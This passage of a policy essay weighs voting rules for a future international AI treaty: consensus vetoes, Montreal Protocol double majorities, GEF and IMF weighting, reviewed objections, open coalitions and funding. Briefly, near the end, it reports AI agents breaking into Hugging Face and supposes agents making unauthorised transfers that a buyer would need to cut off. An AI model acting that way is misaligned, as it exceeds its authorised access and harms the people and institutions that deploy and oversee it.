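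| Measure | Main blockers | Great powers among them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on producing material for nuclear weapons | Pakistan since 2009; earlier disputes involved China and the United States | Only in the earlier disputes | No treaty |
| Adoption of the test ban, 1996 | India | None | The General Assembly adopted it |
| Entry into force of the test ban | Nine states | China, Russia, United States | Not in force |
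| Climate package, 2010 | Bolivia | None | The chair overruled Bolivia |
| Treaty talks on autonomous weapons, 2026 | United States, Russia, Israel | United States, Russia | Two more years of drafting |

Bolivia is the only blocking state here that resembles the small, poor country that defenders of the veto usually have in mind, and the chair overruled it. Pakistan's veto has held because a ban on producing fissile material would not achieve its purpose without Pakistan. Great powers are even harder to bypass, and unlike Bolivia, they can retaliate against states that try.

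These five well-known disputes are a small sample, and they leave out cases where a small state quietly got a sentence removed before a vote. Still, they suggest that a tiny country is less likely to block a safety measure than the arithmetic implies. A consensus rule for AI would more often protect the United States, China or Russia from a majority that includes most weaker states.

### Measures that need everybody

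How much harm one state's refusal does depends on whose effort the measure requires. Like Krisch, the economist Scott Barrett sorts problems this way. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), he sorts public goods, which benefit everyone, including those who didn't help provide them. One capable country could deflect an asteroid and save the rest. Eradicating smallpox required every country where the virus was circulating to stop it. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and if Somalia had turned vaccinators away, the disease could have spread again from there. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions lies in between, because the result depends on total emissions and a few large emitters produce most of them.

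AI safety measures include all of these types. A good test for dangerous capabilities is like the asteroid mission, since one laboratory can develop it and let everyone use it. Incident reporting gets better as more countries take part but doesn't need all of them. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is closer to smallpox eradication, since it needs enforcement almost everywhere.

If one uncontrollable AI could endanger the whole world, a single state outside the agreement could defeat a limit on training, just as a single country could have defeated smallpox eradication. But smallpox could survive wherever there were people to infect, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and the expertise to use them. Only states that could provide these, or help someone else get them, can defeat the limit by staying out.

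### Whose refusal could defeat a training limit?

Any serious limit on training would need the United States and China, because these two governments can defeat it under any voting rule by letting their companies ignore it. A chart by Dror Poleg, using data up to August 2026, shows that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models. According to the research group Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15% (GPU clusters are large groups of AI chips). Epoch AI also found that five American companies owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025.

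The states that control the chip supply matter too. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The most advanced chips also depend on Dutch lithography machines. If Taiwan or the Netherlands refused to help enforce the limit, developers trying to escape it could keep buying chips, at least until Washington used its leverage. Taiwan is not a UN member, so one of the governments whose cooperation matters most would have no vote in a UN body.

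Countries with large data centres, such as Malaysia, could host a forbidden run. The lower the limit, the more countries could do so. An H100 chip can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so a run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations would take 1,000 chips about a month. That many chips is about 0.006% of the world's supply, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. At the price Scher and colleagues give, they would cost about $31 million, which many governments and companies could afford.

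If the limit were a hundred times higher, breaking it in a month would take about 100,000 chips, worth some $3 billion. Far fewer countries could host that many chips unnoticed. So the stricter the limit, the more states can undermine it by refusing to take part.

Better methods also help anyone trying to evade a limit. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) because its data was carefully selected and cleaned. A developer might not need to buy chips, either. Epoch AI points out that much AI compute is not used by the top laboratories, so there is plenty for others to rent.

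Finally, a state with few chips could invite developers who want to escape the limit, much as some countries register foreign ships under lenient rules. It would need more chips, which is why the MIRI draft denies them to outsiders and allows harsher measures if that fails.

Most UN members have none of these means. If Tuvalu stayed out of a training limit and never hosted a data centre, nobody would be less safe. If Tuvalu had a veto, its refusal would leave everyone without the limit. If, say, a dozen states mattered and each had a 99% chance of approving, all of them would approve 89% of the time. Giving the other 181 states a veto too would cut that to 14%.

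The dozen states whose cooperation the limit needs also have the most money at stake, so 99% is too optimistic for them. No voting rule can remove that obstacle, but giving every state a veto adds another by letting states whose cooperation isn't needed block the limit too.

### What delay means for AI

AI models may change a great deal while governments argue. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

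At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, the time Guterres gave governments to develop an AI risk framework. Over the two years set aside for drafting rules on autonomous weapons, it would grow about a hundredfold, from tasks that take a person 27 hours to tasks that take more than a year of full-time work. The trend should not be extended over the thirteen years since the weapons talks began, because it would imply growth by a factor of about ten trillion.

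The estimate has some weaknesses. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. The same multiplier can therefore represent very different amounts of progress, though the relationship was steadier for tasks longer than half an hour. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With a 10% error in the doubling time, the horizons would still grow at least 65-fold over two years.

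A longer time horizon means that a rule drafted for the models of late 2026 would take effect among models that can do much more, though it doesn't by itself make a model dangerous. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by the World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, calls for a framework based on broad consensus, with widely accepted standards "at the earliest opportunity". Governments may well have to choose between broad consensus and early standards.

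### Rules made in a hurry

A defender of the veto can reply that hasty rules are often bad, and that the power to block gives governments time to think. An American computer crime law of 1984, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse. Chesterman gives examples of regulating both too early and too late. The United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001, while governments did little about social media for two decades and are still struggling with the harm.

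He also cites a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A technology is easiest to control early on, when nobody knows enough about its effects to control it well. By the time the effects are clear, control has become expensive. A limit of 10²⁴ operations could be much too strict if developers learn to make larger models safe, or much too lax if they learn to build dangerous ones with less compute. Malaysia could lose an industry if the limit is too strict, and everyone could suffer if it is too lax.

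This is a good argument for taking some time over a rule, but a veto guarantees only delay. In Geneva, Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of meetings where delegates could have discussed the weapons. The veto can also make a hasty rule harder to fix. If changing a compute limit also requires consensus, any country that gains from an outdated limit can block the change.

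## Can weaker states be protected without giving each one a veto?

Members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can vote to tighten its limits, and the result binds even those who voted no. Weaker states can block a change, but only as a group. A similar rule for AI is one of several arrangements that might protect them from the AI powers without giving any single government a veto.

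### A majority on each side

The treaty uses a double majority, meaning that a decision needs a majority in each of two groups of states. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out the procedure for deeper cuts in a chemical it already covers:

1. The secretariat circulates the proposed cut at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties make every effort to reach consensus.
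3. If they fail, they vote. The cut needs two thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. It binds every party six months after the official notice goes out, unless the parties choose another date.

In *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance*, Meyer (2014) observes that international bodies can rarely bind members that disagree. He names these adjustments and the Security Council's orders as exceptions.

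The power covers only chemicals already on the treaty's lists. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added a group of gases used for cooling, and 176 of the 198 parties have ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* (2026). An AI treaty could copy this division. A vote might lower a limit on training runs from 10²⁴ to 10²³ operations for everyone, while a new limit on research into algorithms would bind only the states that ratified it. A state would then know before joining which rules a later vote could change.

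The original rule was worse for developing countries. The two-thirds majority had to include parties that together accounted for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the heaviest users. *The London Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 1990) replaced that test with the two group majorities. If an AI body applied the old test to compute, the United States would have a veto, because most of the world's AI compute is American.

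The group majorities now protect rich countries more than poor ones. About three-quarters of the 198 parties are developing countries. If every party votes, any 67 can defeat a cut by denying it two thirds, and 67 is fewer than half of the developing countries. Requiring a majority of developing countries therefore gives them no extra protection, while requiring a majority of the richer countries lets about 25 of them block a cut that everyone else wants. The developing countries' majority would matter only if they made up less than two thirds of the states voting. That could happen if the poorest could not afford to send delegates, and it was a bigger concern in 1990, when China and India had not yet joined.

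It's hard to know how the rule would work in a serious dispute, because the parties have relied on consensus for nearly forty years. In 2026 rival candidates for a committee seat threatened to force the first vote in the treaty's history, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves it. The possibility of a vote may be enough to discourage a lone objector. But the Secretariat reports that at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties left proposals on monitoring stations and illegal trade undecided because they could not agree.

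An AI version would have to be quicker, because six months' notice and a six-month delay take a year, which is a long time at the pace of AI progress METR has measured.

### One AI vote under three rules

Two other institutions take financial contributions into account in their voting. The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects in developing countries. Its council has 32 members, with 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and 2 from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, according to GEF (2024). If the council cannot reach consensus, a formal vote needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of countries that provided 60% of the contributions. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires 85% of its weighted votes for its biggest decisions, so the United States, with about 16.5%, can block them alone.

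In a hypothetical vote, forty states decide whether to cap training compute. Ten are large producers, including the United States and China, that have most of the world's AI compute, and the other thirty are weaker states. Under the Montreal rule, the cap needs at least 27 votes, including 16 from the weaker states and 6 from the producers. The GEF and IMF rules use weights, which in this example are 36% for the United States, 16% for China, 4.5% for each of the other eight producers and 0.4% for each weaker state. The GEF rule requires at least 24 states that together hold at least 60% of the weight, and the IMF rule requires 85%.

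| Who votes against the cap | Montreal rule | GEF rule | IMF rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weaker state | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Twenty weaker states | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| China | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The United States | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The United States and China | Passes | Fails | Fails |

Weaker states need 14 objectors to stop the cap under the Montreal rule and 17 under the GEF rule. Under the IMF rule, all thirty of them could vote no and still lose, because they have only 12% of the weight. In the real IMF, though, developing countries hold well over 15% of the votes, so a large enough group of them can block. Changes to the IMF's founding treaty also need the approval of three fifths of the members.

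Under the GEF rule, the two AI powers can block the cap together, but neither can do so alone. These weights still favor the United States, which needs only one other producer to block, while China needs six of the eight if the United States votes yes. China would probably object to this as unfair.

The Montreal rule depends on how the treaty sorts its members into groups. The Montreal Protocol gives special terms to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the main chemicals, and an AI treaty could use compute per person in the same way. If it copied the Protocol's list of developing countries instead, China would vote as part of the weaker states' group.

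None of the three rules would let Malaysia alone stop a cap aimed at its data centres.

### Ignoring a lone objector

A body can also keep consensus but disregard one state's objection. In January 1992 the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe agreed that it could take political steps without the consent of a state responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its commitments on human rights and democracy. Diplomats call this exception consensus minus one. Six months later the members used it to suspend Yugoslavia during the war in Bosnia.

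A single ally can block the procedure on the offending state's behalf. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, for example, Belarus could have blocked any attempt to use it against Russia.

In an AI treaty, a narrow exception of this kind would stop a state that hosts a forbidden training run from vetoing the response to it, but it would not help governments adopt the limit. A broader version would ignore a single objection to any proposal. If each of 193 states independently approves with probability 0.99, the chance of at most one objection is about 42% (0.99^193 + 193 × 0.01 × 0.99^192), compared with 14% under full consensus. Ignoring up to three objections raises the chance of adoption to about 87%.

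The broader version would not protect a small state with a sound complaint that no other state shares, but it would still let the United States and Russia block a proposal together.

### Making objectors give reasons

Christiano's view is that a state may refuse only for a good reason, but this leaves open who should judge the reason. In the commission that manages fishing on the high seas of the South Pacific, an independent panel does. A member can object to a catch limit only if the limit discriminates against it unjustifiably or conflicts with international law, including the commission's own treaty. The member must also adopt another measure with an equivalent effect. The objection exempts only that member from the limit.

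In 2013 the commission gave Russia no share of the jack mackerel catch, and Russia objected. The panel agreed that the decision was discriminatory, but it found that Russia's substitute measure would not protect the fish as well as the original and recommended a different one. In 2018 another panel rejected an objection from Ecuador.

This would suit Malaysia better than any of the voting rules. If a treaty closed its data centres while similar ones stayed open elsewhere, Malaysia could ask for an exemption and offer inspections instead. A government that wanted to host developers escaping the cap would have to propose an equally good way of preventing dangerous training, which would defeat the purpose of hosting them.

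This approach is weaker for AI because nobody can measure an equivalent effect there as easily as a tonne of fish. Much of the expertise is in the companies whose models the treaty would limit, so a panel might depend on their advice. Weaker states would also want a say in choosing the reviewers, perhaps through a list approved by a majority in both groups. A cruder option, common in technical agencies, is to let a change take effect unless enough members object by a deadline.

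### Starting with a few states

Governments that want a limit do not have to wait for all the others. The Montreal Protocol could take effect once eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it, if they accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricts. It took effect in 1989 and now has 198 parties.

The same threshold for AI compute would let the United States keep the treaty from taking effect, because all other states together have far less than two thirds of the compute. Without a threshold, willing states could begin at once, but their limit would not cover most of the compute that matters. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the Paris Call for AI Security, according to allAfrica. French President Macron wants to make market access conditional on agreement with its principles, which would put at least some pressure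 on companies whose governments stay out.

Founders may also set the terms for states that join later. A state that joins the Montreal Protocol late must accept all the duties then in force, subject to allowances for developing countries, and cannot make reservations. The founders of an AI coalition could likewise write a compute cap in 2027 and offer it to Malaysia in 2030 with no chance to negotiate.

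The ozone treaty's founders reopened its terms in 1990, adding the group majorities and a fund for developing countries, and China and India joined over the next two years. But those two countries had leverage because they could have produced enough of the chemicals to undo everyone else's cuts. Tuvalu could not have got the same terms by staying away, since it had no comparable capacity.

The founders' obligations to outsiders depend on how the founders treat them. A coalition that limits only its own developers owes others little more than openness about its actions. If it also cuts off their chips, it owes them a way to avoid the penalty without accepting the founders' authority. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with outsiders in the chemicals it controls, and Krisch cites this link between membership and trade as an example of how a treaty can discourage free riding. But the parties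 could exempt an outsider that fully complied with the limits and submitted its data. An AI coalition could sell chips on similar terms to a country that observed the cap and accepted inspections but did not want to sign.

New members should also be able to join without the founders' permission. Otherwise a founder could block them, as Russia has blocked Montenegro from joining the Wassenaar Arrangement. A fixed date for renegotiating the cap would give latecomers a chance to change it, provided the old cap did not stay in force if the talks failed.

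### Access in exchange for limits

Indonesia used its virus samples to win a promise of vaccines, but most weaker states have nothing comparable to withhold from AI developers. The Montreal Protocol makes payment part of the treaty through its Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying. Richer parties pay into the fund in shares based on the scale the UN uses for its own budget.

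States often make concessions before they receive what they were promised in return. Meyer imagines a developing country that accepts stronger intellectual property rules now in exchange for cuts in farm subsidies later. If the subsidy talks produce too little, the country can hold the others to the bargain by blocking the result. This is one of the better arguments for a veto, because AI agreements could involve the same delay. A country might, for example, accept a compute cap in 2027 in exchange for chips due in 2029.

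The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances protects developing countries without giving each one a veto. Under Article 5, a developing country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the secretariat that it cannot comply because it did not receive funding or technology. The other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met and decided what to do. If they cannot reach consensus, they decide by a double majority.

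Governments should be careful about copying this in an AI treaty. A few years' delay by a country that uses little of a chemical does limited damage to the ozone layer, while a single forbidden training run might cause great harm. Governments could make reporting and inspection duties depend on funding, but the ban on the most dangerous runs should apply even if the funding doesn't arrive.

The fund's recent budgets show how much a promise of money is worth:

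| Period | Agreed budget | New contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | $540 million | $475 million |
| 2024–2026 | Just under $1 billion | – |
| 2027–2029 | $695 million | $360 million |

The first row comes from IISD's *Montreal Protocol Concludes Multilateral Fund Replenishment Talks*. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023) calls the second budget the largest ever. For the third budget, the Ozone Secretariat adds $335 million in carried-over money to the new contributions.

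allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test* (2026) reports that the treaty's expert panel put the need for 2027–2029 at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion. The agreed budget covers 41% to 57% of that. The secretariat calls the support adequate, but many delegates said it did not reflect the real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The unspent $335 million suggests that cash was not the only thing holding projects back.

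The double majority could not have fixed this. Developing countries had enough votes to reject $695 million, but a higher figure also needed a majority of the richer countries, which provide the money. Still, the fund was not a failure. The parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, which they probably could not have done if China and India had stayed outside.

Even a fund of this size would buy little computing power for AI. At about $31,000 per chip, $695 million would buy about 22,000 H100s, or 0.13% of the world's supply, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. That is less than half the number the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed Malaysia alone.

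*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes regional hubs, shared access to compute, datasets in more languages, and a trust fund or system of credits. Sharing compute would save money, because a university in Dhaka rarely needs a cluster all year. But contributions to the fund would be voluntary, so weaker states could be bound by limits without any guarantee of payment. Providing AI services over the internet would cost even less and would let the supplier check that nobody was using its chips for a forbidden training run, but the supplier could also cut off access.

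### A cut-off that needs no vote

Buyers also want to be able to turn services off. Mia Mottley wants Barbados to have an emergency "kill switch" for foreign AI models, and allAfrica quotes her as saying that this "has to be a condition of the sale".

A bank in Bridgetown might, for example, use a foreign company's AI agents to process payments. Its contract would let it stop the agents at once, cancel their passwords and block their access to accounts. Ideally the bank could do all this without the supplier's help, since the supplier may have lost control of the agents too. Barbados could require such terms by national law, which no other government could vote down.

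This would protect the bank against an agent that starts making unauthorised transfers, or an update that makes a model less safe, but not against agents the bank never bought. Hugging Face, for example, could not have used a contract to stop the OpenAI agents that broke in last July.

The cut-off also leaves Barbados dependent on the supplier. If a model runs the tax office and the hospitals, turning it off may do more immediate harm than leaving it on, so ministers will hesitate. The supplier can also stop the service, and its contract with Barbados would not protect the country if an American or Chinese law ordered the supplier to stop. The cut-off is useful only if Barbados has a replacement, such as an open model on local machines or staff who still know how to do the work. Local machines may be the harder part. American and Chinese companies run over 90% of the data centres that other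 organisations use for AI work, according to Camelli and de Mooij, and more than 150 countries have no such data centres.

Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so its market is too small to give it much leverage if it insists on this on its own. The fifteen members of the Caribbean Community would have more leverage if they acted together, and more still if they borrowed a clause already required in a large market.

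### Both dangers at once

Weaker states need an arrangement that can restrain the AI powers without letting one obstructive state control the outcome. They also need to know what happens if the United States or China withdraws.

| Design | Can the AI powers dictate terms? | Can one spoiler block? | What if an AI power refuses to take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal rule | Not if enough weaker states object together | No | The limit misses much of the compute |
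| GEF rule | Not if enough weaker states object together | No | The same, but both together can block, so they have less reason to leave |
| IMF rule | Largely, if weights follow compute or money | Only if it is an AI power | It has little reason to leave, since it has a veto |
| Consensus minus one | Not if two states object | Not without an ally | It can stay and block with one ally |
| Reviewed objections | A state can escape an unfair term | No | It can ignore the panel |
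| Open coalition | Yes, if they are the founders | No, but it can host developers from outside | Others can start, with a weaker limit |
| Access for limits | Less easily, if duties depend on payment | It depends on the voting rule | The money and chips may stop |
| Buyer's cut-off | It can't dictate how buyers use the switch | No | Its companies can refuse to sell |

The Montreal rule and reviewed objections work well together. The rule would let a group of weaker states stop terms that hurt them all, and a country singled out by the terms could take its objection to the panel. No single government could block the cap for the others. The combination limits the harm that Buchanan and Tullock associate with being outvoted, while avoiding the difficulty they associate with near-unanimity.

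The combination does nothing to stop the AI powers from leaving. A party can leave the Montreal Protocol on a year's notice after four years of obligations, and an AI treaty would probably allow withdrawal too. If forty states lowered the cap over American and Chinese objections, the two governments could leave and keep training. The IMF rule avoids this only by letting either government block the cap. The GEF rule seems the most plausible middle course, because an AI power that lost a vote would know it might win the next one with help from other states.

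The Netherlands, Taiwan and the European Union could discourage countries from leaving by agreeing to deny supplies or market access to any that did. But the United States has leverage over all three, and they might well back down before it did.

Governments should agree on an AI body's voting rule before they need it. The parties to the UN climate convention still have none. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) reports that at their November 2026 meeting in Antalya, the parties failed to agree on an item about how they make decisions and moved it to the next session's agenda. An AI body that started with consensus would probably need every member's consent to stop using it.
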